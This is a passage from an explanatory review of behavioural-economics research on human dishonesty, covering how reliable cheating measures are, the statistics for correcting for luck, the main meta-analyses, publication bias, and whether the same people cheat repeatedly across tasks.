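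Still, people in the Danish experiment differed widely. Their cheat rates had a standard deviation of 0.39, and the maximum for rates between 0 and 1 is 0.5. With that much variation, one guess at a die roll would have a reliability of at least 0.42, and ten guesses at least 0.88.

Die-roll tasks also let people lie by different amounts. Harmon (2021), in *Measuring Individual Dishonesty Using (Repeated) Probabilistic Lying Games*, describes two players who earn more for reporting higher numbers. One reports a number one higher than the roll whenever the roll is below 6. The other lies only after rolling a 1, and then reports a 6. The first player lies five times as often, but both report each number from 2 to 5 one time in six, and 6 one time in three. A researcher who sees only the reports could not tell these players apart, no matter how many times they rolled.

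Small lies are also harder to detect than large ones. If 30 per cent of people behave like either of Harmon's players and the rest are honest, the reliability of one report is about 0.05, compared with 0.39 when cheaters always report a 6.

### Moshagen and Hilbig's regression

The standard way to analyse a yes-or-no outcome is logistic regression, which estimates how much a characteristic changes the odds of a "yes". In a cheating task, the outcome is whether someone claims a win, so the method groups honest people who really won with those who cheated. As a result, it underestimates the effect of anything that makes people more or less honest.

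If a trait divides people into two groups, with 40 per cent of the first and 20 per cent of the second prepared to lie, the odds of being prepared to lie are 2.67 times as high in the first group. But if each person tosses a coin, 70 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second will claim a win, so the odds of claiming a win are only 1.56 times as high.

In *The statistical analysis of cheating paradigms*, Moshagen and Hilbig (2016) proposed a modified regression to deal with this. As Heck and colleagues describe it, the method estimates each person's probability of being prepared to lie, *dᵢ*, from characteristics such as age or personality. It allows for luck by setting the probability of a claimed win at *dᵢ* + (1 − *dᵢ*)*p*. This is the equation for *q* with a separate *d* for each person. Here *d* includes people who won but would have lied if they had lost.

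The original method requires everybody to have the same chance of winning. Heck and colleagues extended it to combine 16 studies (5,002 responses) whose games differed in how easy they were to win. They show that if 11 per cent of a group are prepared to lie, about 11 per cent will claim a win when an honest win is impossible, 26 per cent when the chance is one in six and 41 per cent when it is one in three. A researcher using an ordinary regression could mistake these differences between games for differences between people.

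Across the 16 studies, an estimated 26 per cent of people were prepared to lie, with a plausible range of 19 to 34 per cent. In most of the studies, people had a one-in-four chance of winning. At the average rate of lying, one report in such a game has a reliability of at most 0.44.

They also simulated how often a study would detect a characteristic that had a small effect on dishonesty. With 400 people, only 14 per cent of the simulated studies produced even moderate evidence for the effect, meaning data at least three times as likely if the effect existed as if it didn't. With 3,200 people, 72 per cent did. In samples of up to 800, the data from the typical simulated study favoured the wrong conclusion that there was no effect. The median sample in earlier research on personality and cheating was 196 people.

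Comparing two cheating tasks is also difficult because luck affects the results of both. Moshagen and Hilbig's regression could be used to predict claimed wins in task B from claimed wins in task A. It would account for luck in B, but the people who claimed a win in A would still include both cheats and honest winners. Thielmann and colleagues have since developed a model that estimates how consistently people cheat across repeated tasks.

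### Borrowing from surveys on sensitive subjects

Survey researchers met a similar problem decades earlier, when they began adding luck to people's answers on purpose. In a randomised-response survey, a private random event such as a die roll helps determine what each person says about a sensitive topic such as drug use. In one version, some people must say "yes" regardless of the truth, so a "yes" doesn't incriminate anyone. The researcher can't tell who had to say "yes", but knows about how many people to expect in that group and can use this to estimate how many would truthfully say "yes".

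The same mathematics applies to the survey and to a coin-flip task because, in both, a known share of innocent people give the same answer as the guilty. Chance makes some people who have never used drugs say "yes" in the survey, and it gives some people in the coin-flip task a win that they can claim honestly.

Researchers can therefore use survey software to analyse cheating tasks. *RRreg* (Heck and Moshagen, 2018) presents a free package for the statistical program R that can do several such analyses. One function estimates the correlation between two noisy yes-or-no measures, even if they contain different amounts of luck, or between two rounds of the same measure. It estimates the uncertainty by repeating the calculation on many artificial samples (bootstrapping). Other functions run a regression like Moshagen and Hilbig's, with or without groups of related responses, or use a noisy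 answer to predict something else.

Heck and Moshagen also use simulations to show how much the added luck reduces precision. They simulated surveys of 1,256 people in which the true answer to a sensitive question correlated at 0.30 with another characteristic. Estimates of that correlation from the true answers had a standard deviation of 0.025 across simulated surveys. Corrected estimates from the scrambled answers still averaged 0.30, but their standard deviation was 0.113. A survey with scrambled answers would need about 20 times as many people to match the precision of one with true answers. The survey design was more complicated than a coin flip, so that multiple doesn't carry over directly to cheating tasks, but they involve the same trade-off.

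### Harmon's cheat rate

In Harmon, each person has a cheat rate, the probability that they will claim a win after losing. If someone claims a win in a share *s* of their rounds, their estimated cheat rate is (*s* − *p*) / (1 − *p*). This is the formula for estimating how many people in a group would lie, applied to one person's rounds.

Even after a single round, the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average, but it is not informative about any one person. After one coin flip, everyone who claims a win gets an estimated cheat rate of 1, and everyone who admits a loss gets an impossible rate of −1.

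Harmon divides the error in the estimate into two parts. The first is luck in the game, because people who win more often than expected look dishonest. The second is chance variation in a person's own lying, so someone who lies about half of their losses on average may lie about all or none of them in a short game. Secretly recording the outcomes removes only the first part. Harmon notes that even the electronic die Kroell and Rustagi used to transmit each roll to the researchers would not perfectly measure a person's general tendency to lie.

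Economists often use the cheat rate to test whether dishonesty predicts something else, such as choice of career. Error in the cheat rate then makes the estimated effect too small. If they instead try to predict dishonesty, the error makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. A correlation shrinks in both cases, which can mislead readers.

To correct for luck, Harmon splits each person's rounds into two halves and estimates the cheat rate separately in each. Luck in one half is independent of luck in the other, so any covariance between the two estimates (their correlation before rescaling to between −1 and 1) must come from real differences between people. This covariance equals the variance of people's true cheat rates. The researcher can then use one half to correct for the error in the other.

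The same idea works for two tasks. If each person plays several rounds of A and several of B, the correlation between their true cheat rates is

covariance of A and B / √(covariance of the two halves of A × covariance of the two halves of B)

This method doesn't assume that people either always cheat or never do, because it uses the data to estimate how much they really differ. It needs at least two rounds of each task, which many experiments don't have, and it is imprecise when there are only a few rounds.

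It also assumes that one round doesn't affect the next. If telling one lie makes the next easier, the two halves will be more alike for that reason, and the researcher will mistake some of the similarity for a stable difference between people. If people instead feel they should be honest for a while after lying, the researcher will underestimate the stable differences. Harmon suggests leaving a gap between the rounds that go into each half. That helps if the effect fades quickly, but not if a person's first lie determines how they play the rest of the game.

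### Honest mistakes in matrix tasks

Matrix tasks with coded answer sheets don't involve this kind of luck, but people can still make honest mistakes on them. In *When Cheating is an Honest Mistake*, Heyman, Vankrunkelsven and colleagues (2020) tested how often people claim too many solutions because they have added up wrongly.

Researchers gave 268 economics students in Belgium four minutes to solve 20 matrices, and promised two randomly chosen students €10 for each solution. The students then put down their pens, separated their worksheets from their answer sheets, and reported their scores only on the answer sheets. The researchers later matched the two sheets using codes in invisible ink. In one of two lecture halls, they projected the correct solutions before the students reported their scores, but students in both halls could report any score they liked.

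In the ordinary hall, 40 per cent of students claimed more solutions than they had found, compared with 16 per cent in the hall where students saw the answers. The difference came almost entirely from students who had circled at least one wrong pair of numbers. Of these students, 75 per cent claimed too many solutions in the ordinary hall and 19 per cent did in the other. Students with no wrong pairs rarely claimed too many in either hall.

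Seeing the answers might have made cheating feel riskier or harder to excuse. Heyman and colleagues reply that it should then have also discouraged over-claiming among students with no wrong pairs, and it didn't. That group had few over-claimers, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed, but honest error is the simpler explanation. Honest errors may be less common in other experiments, because every matrix in this one contained a pair that almost added up to ten or came to eleven, compared with only three of the matrices in the original version.

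These mistakes do not cancel out, because a person who circles a wrong pair and thinks it is right will claim too many solutions. Heyman and colleagues cite an experiment by Kajackaite in which 29 of 100 people over-reported by mistake and only six under-reported.

Suppose that the 16 per cent were the real cheats and the other 24 per cent were honest students who had made mistakes. A score that only marks whether each student over-claimed would then correlate at just 0.53 with actual cheating. If the mistakes were unrelated to cheating on other tasks, the score's correlations with those tasks would shrink to about half their true size.

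Unlike luck with a coin, a weakness in arithmetic lasts from one task to the next. Someone who adds carelessly will probably over-claim on a second set of matrices too, without cheating on either. Honest mistakes can therefore inflate the correlation between two matrix tasks and weaken the correlation between a matrix task and a coin flip. Researchers can reduce this problem by showing people the answers before they report. They can also look for large gaps between claims and worksheets, since few people claim five extra solutions by mistake. Repeating the matrices doesn't help, because the average becomes a more reliable measure of carelessness as well as dishonesty.

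### Reading a null correlation

A hypothetical paper reports a correlation of 0.05 between the wins that 200 people claimed on two private coin flips, and concludes that cheating on one flip is unrelated to cheating on the other. On each flip, 65 per cent claimed a win. Because many of those wins would be real, the claims would correlate at only about 0.23 even if the same people were willing to cheat both times. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the reported correlation runs from about −0.09 to 0.19. Dividing by 0.23 gives a range of about −0.4 to 0.8 for the correlation between cheating on the two flips, so the data are compatible with both no consistency and a great deal of it.

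A reader can check most null results of this kind with a few figures from the paper:

1. For each game of chance with a single win-or-lose report, subtract the chance of an honest win from the share of people who claimed one, and divide by the share who claimed one. This is the highest possible reliability of the report.
2. Multiply the two reliabilities and take the square root. Perfectly consistent cheats would produce a correlation of about this size at most, so a ceiling of 0.2 leaves little room for a study to find anything.
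3. Divide both ends of the confidence interval by that ceiling. If the result still includes large correlations, the study hasn't ruled out consistency. Occasional liars would make the true range wider still.
4. If people played several rounds, look for the correlation between two halves of the same task. When one half of a task barely predicts the other, a low correlation with a different task says little about whether the same people cheat.
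5. In a matrix task, check whether participants saw the correct answers before reporting their scores. If they didn't, some of the apparent cheats were probably bad at sums.

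## What the meta-analyses say, and why they say little about individuals

By 2019, researchers had run hundreds of cheating experiments, but hardly any compared two tasks. Two meta-analyses pool this work and estimate how much people cheat on average. Some of the averages are very similar, but that doesn't show that the same people are cheating in every task.

### Average cheating in four tasks

Gerlach and colleagues included only experiments in which each participant made a single anonymous decision for real rewards, with no risk of punishment. Their abstract counts 565 experiments, although the numbers for the four tasks add up to 558. To compare the tasks, they used a "standardised report":

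standardised report = (average claim − honest average) / (highest possible claim − honest average)

The standardised report is zero if people claim what an honest group would claim, and 100 per cent if everyone claims the maximum. For a die that pays $1 per dot, the honest average is $3.50 and the maximum is $6. People claimed $4.24 on average, so the standardised report was about 30 per cent. Gerlach and colleagues also estimated how many people lied at all.

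| Task | Experiments | Choices | Standardised report | Share who lied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender-receiver game | 165 | 9,243 | 51% | 51% |
| Coin flip | 163 | 13,879 | 31% | 30% |
| Die roll | 129 | 14,835 | 30% | 52% |
| Matrix task | 101 | 6,093 | 17% | 48% |

(The percentages leave out experiments that reminded people of moral rules or told them how others had behaved.)

In every task except the coin flip, about half of the participants seem to have lied, but the estimates don't measure quite the same thing. For die rolls, Gerlach and colleagues estimated lying from how few people reported the lowest-paying number, as Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi had done. People who rolled that number had the most to gain from a lie, so the estimate of 52 per cent is an upper limit for participants in general. For matrix tasks, the 48 per cent includes anyone who claimed too many solutions, and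 Heyman and colleagues' Belgian experiment suggests that some of them had miscounted.

The size of the lies differs more clearly between tasks. In the matrix experiments that recorded individual scores, over-claimers left about 14 matrices unsolved on average and falsely claimed to have solved only four of them. People who lied about die rolls lied closer to the maximum. In experiments with a single roll, 30 per cent of participants reported the highest number and 7 per cent the lowest.

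One explanation is that a perfect matrix score looks more suspicious than a six on a die, since nobody solved every puzzle in 91 per cent of the matrix experiments. Participants may also have sensed that someone was checking. Three quarters of the matrix experiments secretly recorded individual performance, compared with 4 per cent of the die-roll experiments, and people lied less when experiments did this.

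### Who cheats more, and where

Overall, 42 per cent of men and 38 per cent of women lied. The estimated rate of lying fell by 0.28 percentage points per year of age, or about 11 points between the ages of 20 and 60. Economics students were no more dishonest than other students.

The setting mattered more. The share of liars was 49 per cent in laboratories, 41 per cent online or by telephone, and 26 per cent in field experiments. Part of that gap arises because researchers used different tasks in different settings. But after Gerlach and colleagues adjusted for the task and other differences, field experiments still had 15 percentage points fewer liars than laboratory experiments. MTurk workers lied more than students, by 11 points.

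Several of these patterns changed with the task:

- Age made no detectable difference in matrix tasks.
- People who weren't students sent more false messages in sender-receiver games than non-economics students did, by 18 points, but behaved much like them in the other tasks.
- In the 33 studies that varied the reward at random, a larger reward increased lying only in sender-receiver games.
- Gerlach and colleagues cite two multi-country studies that reached different conclusions. People in more corrupt countries claimed more in a die-roll task, but corruption did not predict claims in a coin-flip task.

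Age and gender are characteristics of individuals, so they could make the same people cheat in different tasks, but their effects are far too small to produce much consistency. When 42 per cent of men and 38 per cent of women lie, gender correlates with lying at about 0.04. If two tasks both had that gap and nothing else connected them, lying in one would correlate with lying in the other at about 0.002.

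### How much people leave on the table

Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined 90 studies in which people reported private random outcomes, mostly die rolls and coin flips. Their data cover 270,616 decisions by 44,390 people in 47 countries. They left out sender-receiver games and matrix tasks to study the motives for lying separately from strategy and skill.

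The average standardised report was 0.234, which means that people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. In a typical experiment with a top payment of $1, participants took home 62 cents on average. They would have averaged 50 cents if everyone had been honest and $1 if everyone had lied as much as possible.

Higher stakes hardly changed the average report. The maximum gain from misreporting ranged from a few cents to $50, and an extra dollar changed the standardised report by −0.005 in comparisons between studies and by +0.003 in comparisons within them. Gerlach and colleagues report somewhat more cheating in die-roll and coin-flip tasks, about 30 per cent on the same kind of scale, possibly in part because they excluded experiments with repeated decisions. Abeler and colleagues included those experiments and found that they had lower average reports.

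### Two motives for honesty

Abeler and colleagues also asked why people lie so little. They turned a wide range of theories into mathematical models, discarded those that didn't fit the pooled data, and tested the rest in new experiments with 1,610 people. The theories fall into three families: people may find lying unpleasant in itself, care what others think of them, or compare themselves with other people.

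In one experiment, participants privately drew a chip worth £4 or £10 from an envelope of 50 chips. When five chips were worth £10, an estimated 39 per cent of the people who drew £4 claimed £10. When 30 chips were worth £10, the estimate rose to 67 per cent. This increase makes sense if people worry about looking like liars, because a claim of £10 is more believable when most of the chips are worth that much. The other chips shouldn't matter if people avoid lying only because it makes them feel bad.

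Another experiment tested whether people copy each other. Abeler and colleagues led one group to believe that 41 per cent of earlier participants had claimed £10, and another group to believe that 62 per cent had. In the first group 55 per cent claimed £10, and in the second 49 per cent did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment could have missed an effect smaller than about 15 percentage points, but theories based on social comparison also failed other tests.

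In a third experiment, a computer made the draw, so the experimenters could find out the true number but not who had drawn it. People over-reported much less than after a private draw, and nobody claimed less than they were owed.

Only two of the models survived all the tests. In both, people dislike lying and also dislike being thought of as liars. The models differ in what people want others to believe: either that this particular report is true, or that they are the kind of person who finds lying costly. A simple version of the first model gives each person a satisfaction of

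*r* − 3 (if they lie) − *θ* × (share of liars among people who report *r*)

where *r* is the reported payoff, from 1 to 6, and *θ* is how much the person cares about looking honest. If *θ* varies evenly between 0 and 12 across the population, the model predicts that people will report the six numbers, from lowest to highest, about 7, 13, 17, 17, 20 and 27 per cent of the time. This is close to what real participants do.

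In this version, everyone finds lying equally unpleasant, and people differ only in how much they care about their reputation. Abeler and colleagues point out that models in which people care equally about reputation but differ in how unpleasant they find lying can also fit the data. They also show that the same two theories still fit if everyone has identical preferences. Who lied would then depend only on what they rolled and on chance, and knowing that someone lied once wouldn't help predict whether they would lie again. The pooled data therefore can't show whether some people are consistently more honest than others.

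If there really are two motives, who is more willing to lie could also change from task to task. Suppose Clara dislikes any lie as much as losing $3, whoever knows about it. David dislikes the lie itself only as much as losing $1, but he would also give up $5 to avoid being known to have lied, and proportionally less to avoid a weaker suspicion. In a private die roll where one in five people making the same claim is lying, David dislikes lying as much as losing $2, with $1 for the lie and $1 for the suspicion. In a game where the experimenter can see the lie, his total rises to $6. Clara's stays at $3 in both tasks, so David is more willing than Clara to lie in the die roll but less willing in the game.

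To find out how many people resemble Clara or David, researchers have to measure both motives in the same person. Grundmann, Spantig and Schudy argue in *Heterogeneity in Individual Preferences for Truth-Telling* that aggregate data can't show which types of truth-teller exist or how common each type is. In *Individual Preferences for Truth-Telling*, they describe a paid task they developed to measure the two motives separately in each person.

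### Repeated decisions by one person

Neither meta-analysis gives a figure for how consistently individuals cheat. Gerlach and colleagues excluded repeated decisions because people might learn during an experiment. They also write that they know of no study that followed people's dishonesty as they aged.

Abeler and colleagues included studies with repeated decisions, about six per person on average and as many as 50 in some studies. They report that repetition is associated with significantly lower claims, and that even after many rounds people don't lie as much as they could. Both findings are averages, so claims could be lower because everyone lies a little less, or because some people stop lying while others carry on as before. Abeler and colleagues had the full raw data for 54 of the 90 studies. For the other 36, they had to reconstruct the data from published graphs and tables, so they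 couldn't follow one person from one decision to the next.

### Similar averages and different people

As in the example of 1,000 people, we can learn little from the cheating rates in two tasks about how many people cheat in both. If 51 per cent of people lie in a sender-receiver game and 52 per cent lie about a die roll, anywhere from 3 to 51 per cent could lie in both. The minimum is 3 per cent because the two shares add up to 103 per cent.

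The same calculation is possible for every pair of tasks, using Gerlach and colleagues' estimates and supposing that one population did them all:

| Pair of tasks | Share who lie in each | Share who could lie in both | Possible phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender-receiver game and die roll | 51% and 52% | 3% to 51% | −0.94 to 0.98 |
| Sender-receiver game and matrix task | 51% and 48% | 0% to 48% | −0.98 to 0.94 |
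| Die roll and matrix task | 52% and 48% | 0% to 48% | −1.00 to 0.92 |
| Coin flip and sender-receiver game | 30% and 51% | 0% to 30% | −0.67 to 0.64 |
| Coin flip and die roll | 30% and 52% | 0% to 30% | −0.68 to 0.63 |
| Coin flip and matrix task | 30% and 48% | 0% to 30% | −0.63 to 0.68 |

Unequal cheating rates always limit the values phi can take, and the averages rule out almost nothing more. More experiments wouldn't help, because even perfectly precise averages would allow nearly the same ranges for phi.

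People can also keep the same ranking across tasks when the averages differ, as Anna and Ben did. The average standardised report is 30 per cent for die rolls and 17 per cent for matrices. If each person exaggerated 17/30 as much on the matrices as on the die, the results would match those averages and the correlation between the two tasks would be 1.

Combining samples can even create a correlation that is absent within each one. Suppose that 20 per cent of people in one laboratory cheat in each of two tasks, that 60 per cent do in another, and that cheating in one task is unrelated to cheating in the other within each laboratory. A researcher who combines equal numbers of people from both will find a phi of 0.17, because someone who cheats in one task probably comes from the second laboratory, where cheating in the other task is also more common. Cheating rates vary widely between experiments,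 so researchers who combine several samples should calculate the correlation within each one before averaging.

Studies that put the same people through two tasks are missing. Gerlach and colleagues found that studies comparing any two of their four tasks were rare. They list three, all of which compared die rolls with matrices, and knew of none that compared the sender-receiver game with another task.

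Even those comparisons differ on which task has the higher average. In Gerlach and colleagues' tables, the standardised report in Gravert's experiment is 8 per cent for die rolls and 41 per cent for matrices, while in Kajackaite's it is 49 per cent for random draws and 34 per cent for a matrix task. (Their text describes the two results the other way round.) Gerlach and colleagues describe such comparisons as involving similar groups of participants, but similar groups are not enough to show whether the same people cheat in both tasks.

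### How trustworthy the experiments are

Journals are more likely to publish striking results, which can distort an average of published experiments. Gerlach and colleagues found signs of this bias in almost all their measures. Their corrections lowered the estimates for matrix tasks and die rolls, and one correction raised the estimate for sender-receiver games. These corrections are uncertain because they depend on guesses about which results went unpublished.

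Bartoš (2024), in *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, looked more directly at statistical significance, which is what journals select for. He collected 286 tests of the main claims in the meta-analysis's 130 articles, using the 99 articles that gave enough detail. Of these tests, 193 were significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

Bartoš then used a method called z-curve, which examines how far the significant results lie beyond the threshold for significance. Large, well-designed studies of real effects produce many results far beyond it. In the dishonesty literature, many results cluster just past it, which suggests that weak studies reached significance by chance and that similar studies that didn't reach it went unpublished. Bartoš estimates that only 38 per cent of the significant results would be significant again in an exact repetition (95 per cent interval 26 to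 49 per cent), and that only 8 per cent of all the tests researchers ran, published or not, were significant.

That second estimate sets a limit on false positives. When there is no real effect, 5 per cent of tests are still significant by chance. If just 8.2 per cent of all tests are significant, false positives could account for as much as

(1/0.082 − 1) × (0.05/0.95) = 0.59

or 59 per cent of the significant results. This is a worst case, and the interval around it runs from 22 to 100 per cent.

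Bartoš also checked the 61 articles that had more than one test. Chance alone should make honest results vary, but in 11 of the articles they varied suspiciously little. He coded all the tests himself, which could have introduced bias, but replacing a quarter of them with simulated results from strong studies didn't change his conclusions much. Every article dates from before 2019, so newer research may be better.

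These problems mainly affect claims that some treatment, such as a dim room or a moral reminder, changes how much people cheat. Even if such a claim is false, some people may still consistently cheat more than others. For example, the multi-laboratory replication found no benefit from recalling the Ten Commandments. If the reminder has no effect, each person may cheat as much with it as without it, which is consistent with stable differences between people. The failed replication does give a reason to doubt Gerlach and colleagues' estimate that moral cues reduce cheating, because that estimate rests partly on the original experiment.

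Retractions have a similarly limited effect. Bartoš cites retractions by the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2021 and *Psychological Science* in 2023. The paper retracted in 2021, by Shu, Mazar and colleagues, reported that people cheat less if they sign a form before filling it in rather than afterwards. Five of the 101 matrix experiments in the 2019 meta-analysis came from that paper, with 161 participants in total. Removing those experiments would lower the average standardised report by less than one percentage point.

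A bigger worry is that so many matrix experiments are hard to check. According to their appendix, Gerlach and colleagues couldn't get the original data for 48 of the 101 matrix experiments, compared with 13 of the 129 die-roll experiments. Researchers need this kind of data to test whether individuals cheat consistently.

Selective publication can also distort correlations between tasks if researchers report only the significant ones. In a study of 100 people, a correlation must be at least about 0.2 to be significant. If luck has reduced the expected correlation to 0.1, about one study in six will find a significant positive correlation, and all of those correlations will be about double the expected value or more. Selection then raises published correlations while luck lowers them, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. Researchers who want to argue that honesty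 depends on the situation may also prefer to publish correlations near zero.

Participants' suspicions can also distort correlations between tasks. In some sender-receiver experiments, the researchers misled participants, for example by inventing a receiver. The share of false messages was 12 percentage points lower in those experiments, and Gerlach and colleagues suggest that participants may have suspected a trick and tried to look good. A person who distrusts experimenters may behave honestly in every task, while one who trusts them may cheat in every task. Cheating would then correlate across tasks even if the two people were equally dishonest when they felt unobserved.

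## The same people in repeated and similar tasks

The simplest way to test whether the same people cheat twice is to give them the same task twice. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi did this by accident when they ran their die-roll task at the end of other researchers' sessions for nearly three years, and some students took part more than once. They compared names and fields of study and found 111 people who had done the task in at least two sessions.

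As a group, these people became much less honest. On their first visit, 52 per cent claimed four or five francs, the two highest payoffs. On their second, 77 per cent did. Honest reporting would have given 33 per cent. Greedier students don't seem to have been more likely to return, because on their first visit the returners had behaved much like the students who came only once. The returners may have come to believe that everyone cheats. When the researchers asked 60 other people to guess what participants had claimed, newcomers guessed that 28 per cent had claimed five francs, while people who had done the task guessed 48 per cent.

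Students who claimed more the first time still tended to claim more the second time:

| First report | People | Claimed 0 to 3 francs the second time | Claimed 4 or 5 francs the second time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 francs | 53 | 34% | 66% |
| 4 francs | 23 | 13% | 87% |
| 5 francs | 35 | 11% | 89% |

Even if people were as consistent as possible, luck would keep the gap between students with a high first report and the rest small, because honest students sometimes roll high too. If cheats always claim four or five francs and everyone else reports the true roll, the totals imply that 28 per cent of the students were prepared to cheat the first time and 66 per cent the second. If everyone in the first group was also in the second, 86 per cent of the students with a high first report should have made a high second report, compared with 69 per cent of the rest. The actual figures were 88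 and 66 per cent, a gap of about 22 percentage points.

The results therefore fit the nested pattern that the threshold account predicts, in which people who cheat the first time cheat again and others join them. But with only 111 people, the results could also fit much less consistent behavior. When Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi compared the second reports across all six payoffs, they found no statistically significant differences between the three groups.

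If the pattern is nested, people who were honest the second time should also have been honest the first time. Most of the 25 students who claimed three francs or less on their second visit were probably honest, since cheaters would usually have claimed more. Their first reports were spread fairly evenly over the six payoffs, as honest reports would be.

The size of the lie was less stable. Of the 23 students who had first claimed four francs, 15 claimed five the second time, far more than would be expected to roll a 5 by chance. A student who tells a small lie the first time may therefore lie again but tell a bigger one.

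Reis and colleagues found that dishonesty rose markedly between two mind games, but Abeler and colleagues found no clear trend towards more or less honesty as people made repeated decisions. Both results describe average honesty, and the people who cheat more than others in one task can still do so in the next, whether the average rises or falls.

### Ten rounds in three countries

Researchers can see individual patterns directly when they have more rounds and a record of every lie. Duch, Laroze and Zakharov (2018), in *Is Cheating a National Pastime?*, studied 1,080 people in the UK, Russia and Chile. In each of ten rounds, participants spent a minute adding pairs of two-digit numbers and earned money for each correct answer. They then declared all, some or none of their earnings. The experimenters took a fixed share of the declared amount, usually 10, 20 or 30 per cent, and redistributed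 it within a group of four. The computer recorded each person's actual earnings, so the researchers could not mistake luck for lying.

More than half of the participants did the same thing in all ten rounds: 27 per cent always declared nothing, 15 per cent always declared everything and 14 per cent always declared part of their earnings. Chance cannot explain this, because even if one response had made up half of all decisions, fewer than one in 1,000 people choosing independently each round would have given the same response all ten times.

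With a looser standard of eight rounds out of ten, 78 per cent of people had a steady pattern, though the usual pattern differed greatly by country:

| Declared in at least eight of the ten rounds | Chile | Russia | UK | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12% | 28% | 52% | 35% |
| Part of their earnings | 25% | 41% | 14% | 24% |
| Everything | 39% | 7% | 14% | 20% |
| No steady pattern | 23% | 23% | 20% | 22% |

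At least three quarters of the participants in each country had a steady pattern. The consistency therefore doesn't come from combining samples with different cheating rates, which can make people look more consistent than they are. Only 7 to 12 per cent of participants in each country used all three responses at least once.

Duch and colleagues think many people follow a rule of thumb. Participants who declared everything or nothing decided quickly, while those who declared part of their earnings took longer. Behaviour changed little when the experimenters deducted a different share or gave some participants an unearned bonus.

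Ten decisions in one 90-minute session are still a weak test of character. Someone who settles on an answer in the first round can repeat it without thinking. The "part of their earnings" category is also so broad that a person who declares 90 per cent in one round and 10 per cent in the next counts as consistent. Participants learned after every round how much they had received from the rest of their group, so some may have kept declaring nothing because the others seemed to be doing the same.

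The steady trait may be generosity rather than honesty, because part of any money declared went to other people. Duch and colleagues also had participants divide a sum of money with a stranger who had no say. Those who kept more for themselves were more likely to declare nothing in the main task. But in some sessions, participants finished by rolling a die in private for money, and those inclined to cheat in the main task were also more likely to cheat on the die. Lying about the die took no money from the group, so selfishness towards the group can't be the whole explanation.

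### Stable differences and persistence

People might repeat a lie because they were more willing to lie than others from the start. Their lying might also persist because the first lie made the next one feel easier, or committed them to a particular interpretation of the task.

Suppose that 1,000 people each lose two coin flips, and that each has a 30 per cent chance of lying about the first loss. Telling that lie raises a person's chance of lying about the second loss to 60 per cent, while everyone else's chance stays at 30 per cent. About 300 people lie the first time, and about 180 of them lie again. Of the 700 who were honest, about 210 lie the second time. Lying on the two flips correlates at about 0.28, even though everyone was equally honest at the start.

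An employer who wants less cheating could try to hire honest people if the cause is stable differences between people. If the cause is persistence, it would make more sense to prevent the first lie, because anyone might have told it.

Watching the same people repeat one task can't separate the two explanations. An experimenter can separate them by randomly choosing some people to face a stronger temptation first, then giving everyone the same task. Random assignment gives the groups, on average, the same mix of honest and dishonest people. If the group that faced the stronger temptation still cheats more when everyone does the same task, its earlier experience must be responsible.

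### Reversing the incentives

Belot and van de Ven (2019), in *Is Dishonesty Persistent?*, ran this kind of experiment at the University of Amsterdam. They used a version of the sender-receiver game in which a seller privately drew a green card for a good product or a red card for a bad one. The seller reported a colour to the buyer, the two talked for a minute and a half, and the buyer guessed the card's colour. Buyers earned money for guessing correctly, while sellers earned more if the buyer guessed green, so a seller with a red card had a reason to lie.

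With high incentives, a seller earned €30 if the buyer guessed green and nothing otherwise. With low incentives, the amounts were €18 and €12, so persuading the buyer was worth €6. One group of sellers had high incentives for the first six to eight rounds and low incentives for the rest. The other group had the opposite order.

Belot and van de Ven describe persistence with a simple equation for the average rate of lying in the second part:

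lying rate = *a* + (1 − *λ*)*b* × (high incentives now) + *λb* × (high incentives before)

Each bracketed statement equals 1 if true and 0 if false. The rate under low incentives is *a*, and high incentives add *b*. If *λ* is 0, only the present incentives matter. If *λ* is 1, people keep behaving as though the old incentives were still in place.

In the first experiment, with 138 students, the group that began with high incentives lied about 87 per cent of its red cards. When the incentives fell, the rate dropped to 27 per cent. This was lower than the 48 per cent among sellers who had low incentives from the start, whereas persistent dishonesty would have made it higher.

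In the other group, the rate of lying rose only from 48 to 54 per cent when incentives increased, well short of 87 per cent. Starting with lower incentives may have kept people more honest, or lying may have become less common as the session went on. A general decline would affect both groups in the second part, so comparing them cancels it out. According to the equation, the difference between them should be (1 − 2*λ*)*b*. It was 27 percentage points, and *b*, estimated from the first part, was 39. This gives a *λ* of about 0.15, but with roughly 35 sellers in each group, the margin of error easily includes zero.

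A second experiment, in which 188 people communicated by online chat, tested for the decline directly. In the second part, sellers who had low incentives throughout lied after 49 per cent of red cards, compared with 37 per cent for sellers who had switched from high incentives to low ones. The gap could be due to chance, but it is in the opposite direction from what we would expect if a period of heavy lying left people more dishonest.

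Belot and van de Ven conclude that the adage "Once a cheater always a cheater" doesn't apply here. Their results support this in the sense that past incentives didn't affect later cheating, but some people could still be consistently more willing to lie than others. If 100 sellers each had a fixed price for lying, 87 might lie for €30, and 27 of those 87 for €6. Their ranking by willingness to lie would stay the same, yet past incentives would have no effect, because the same 27 would lie for €6 whatever had happened earlier. Even then, the correlation between cheating in the two parts would be only 0.24, because the cheating rates are so far apart.

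The experiment compares the averages of randomly assigned groups, so stable differences between sellers cancel out. The "no persistence" result therefore doesn't show whether individual sellers were consistent. To test that, a researcher would have to check whether the sellers who lied most in the first part also lied most within their own group in the second. Belot and van de Ven also point out that habits take time to form, so longer exposure to high incentives might have a lasting effect that one session can't reveal.

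### Sliding into constant cheating

Some people change during a long task. Reeck and Ariely (2025), in *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions*, showed 36 students a box of dots for one second at a time and asked which side of a diagonal line had more. After 100 practice trials, the students did another 100 for money. They earned half a cent for answering "left" and five cents for "right", whether or not the answer was correct. In 52 of the trials the left side had more dots, so a truthful answer earned the student four and a half cents less than a false one.

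During practice, students wrongly answered "right" on about 9 per cent of those 52 trials. When money was involved, they did so on 51 per cent. Reeck and Ariely counted a student as having moved to "continuous cheating" if the student gave the better-paid answer on every one of at least the last 10 per cent of the tempting trials. Of the 36 students, 19 met this definition. Their unbroken runs began at trial 41 on average, with a range from trial 3 to trial 89.

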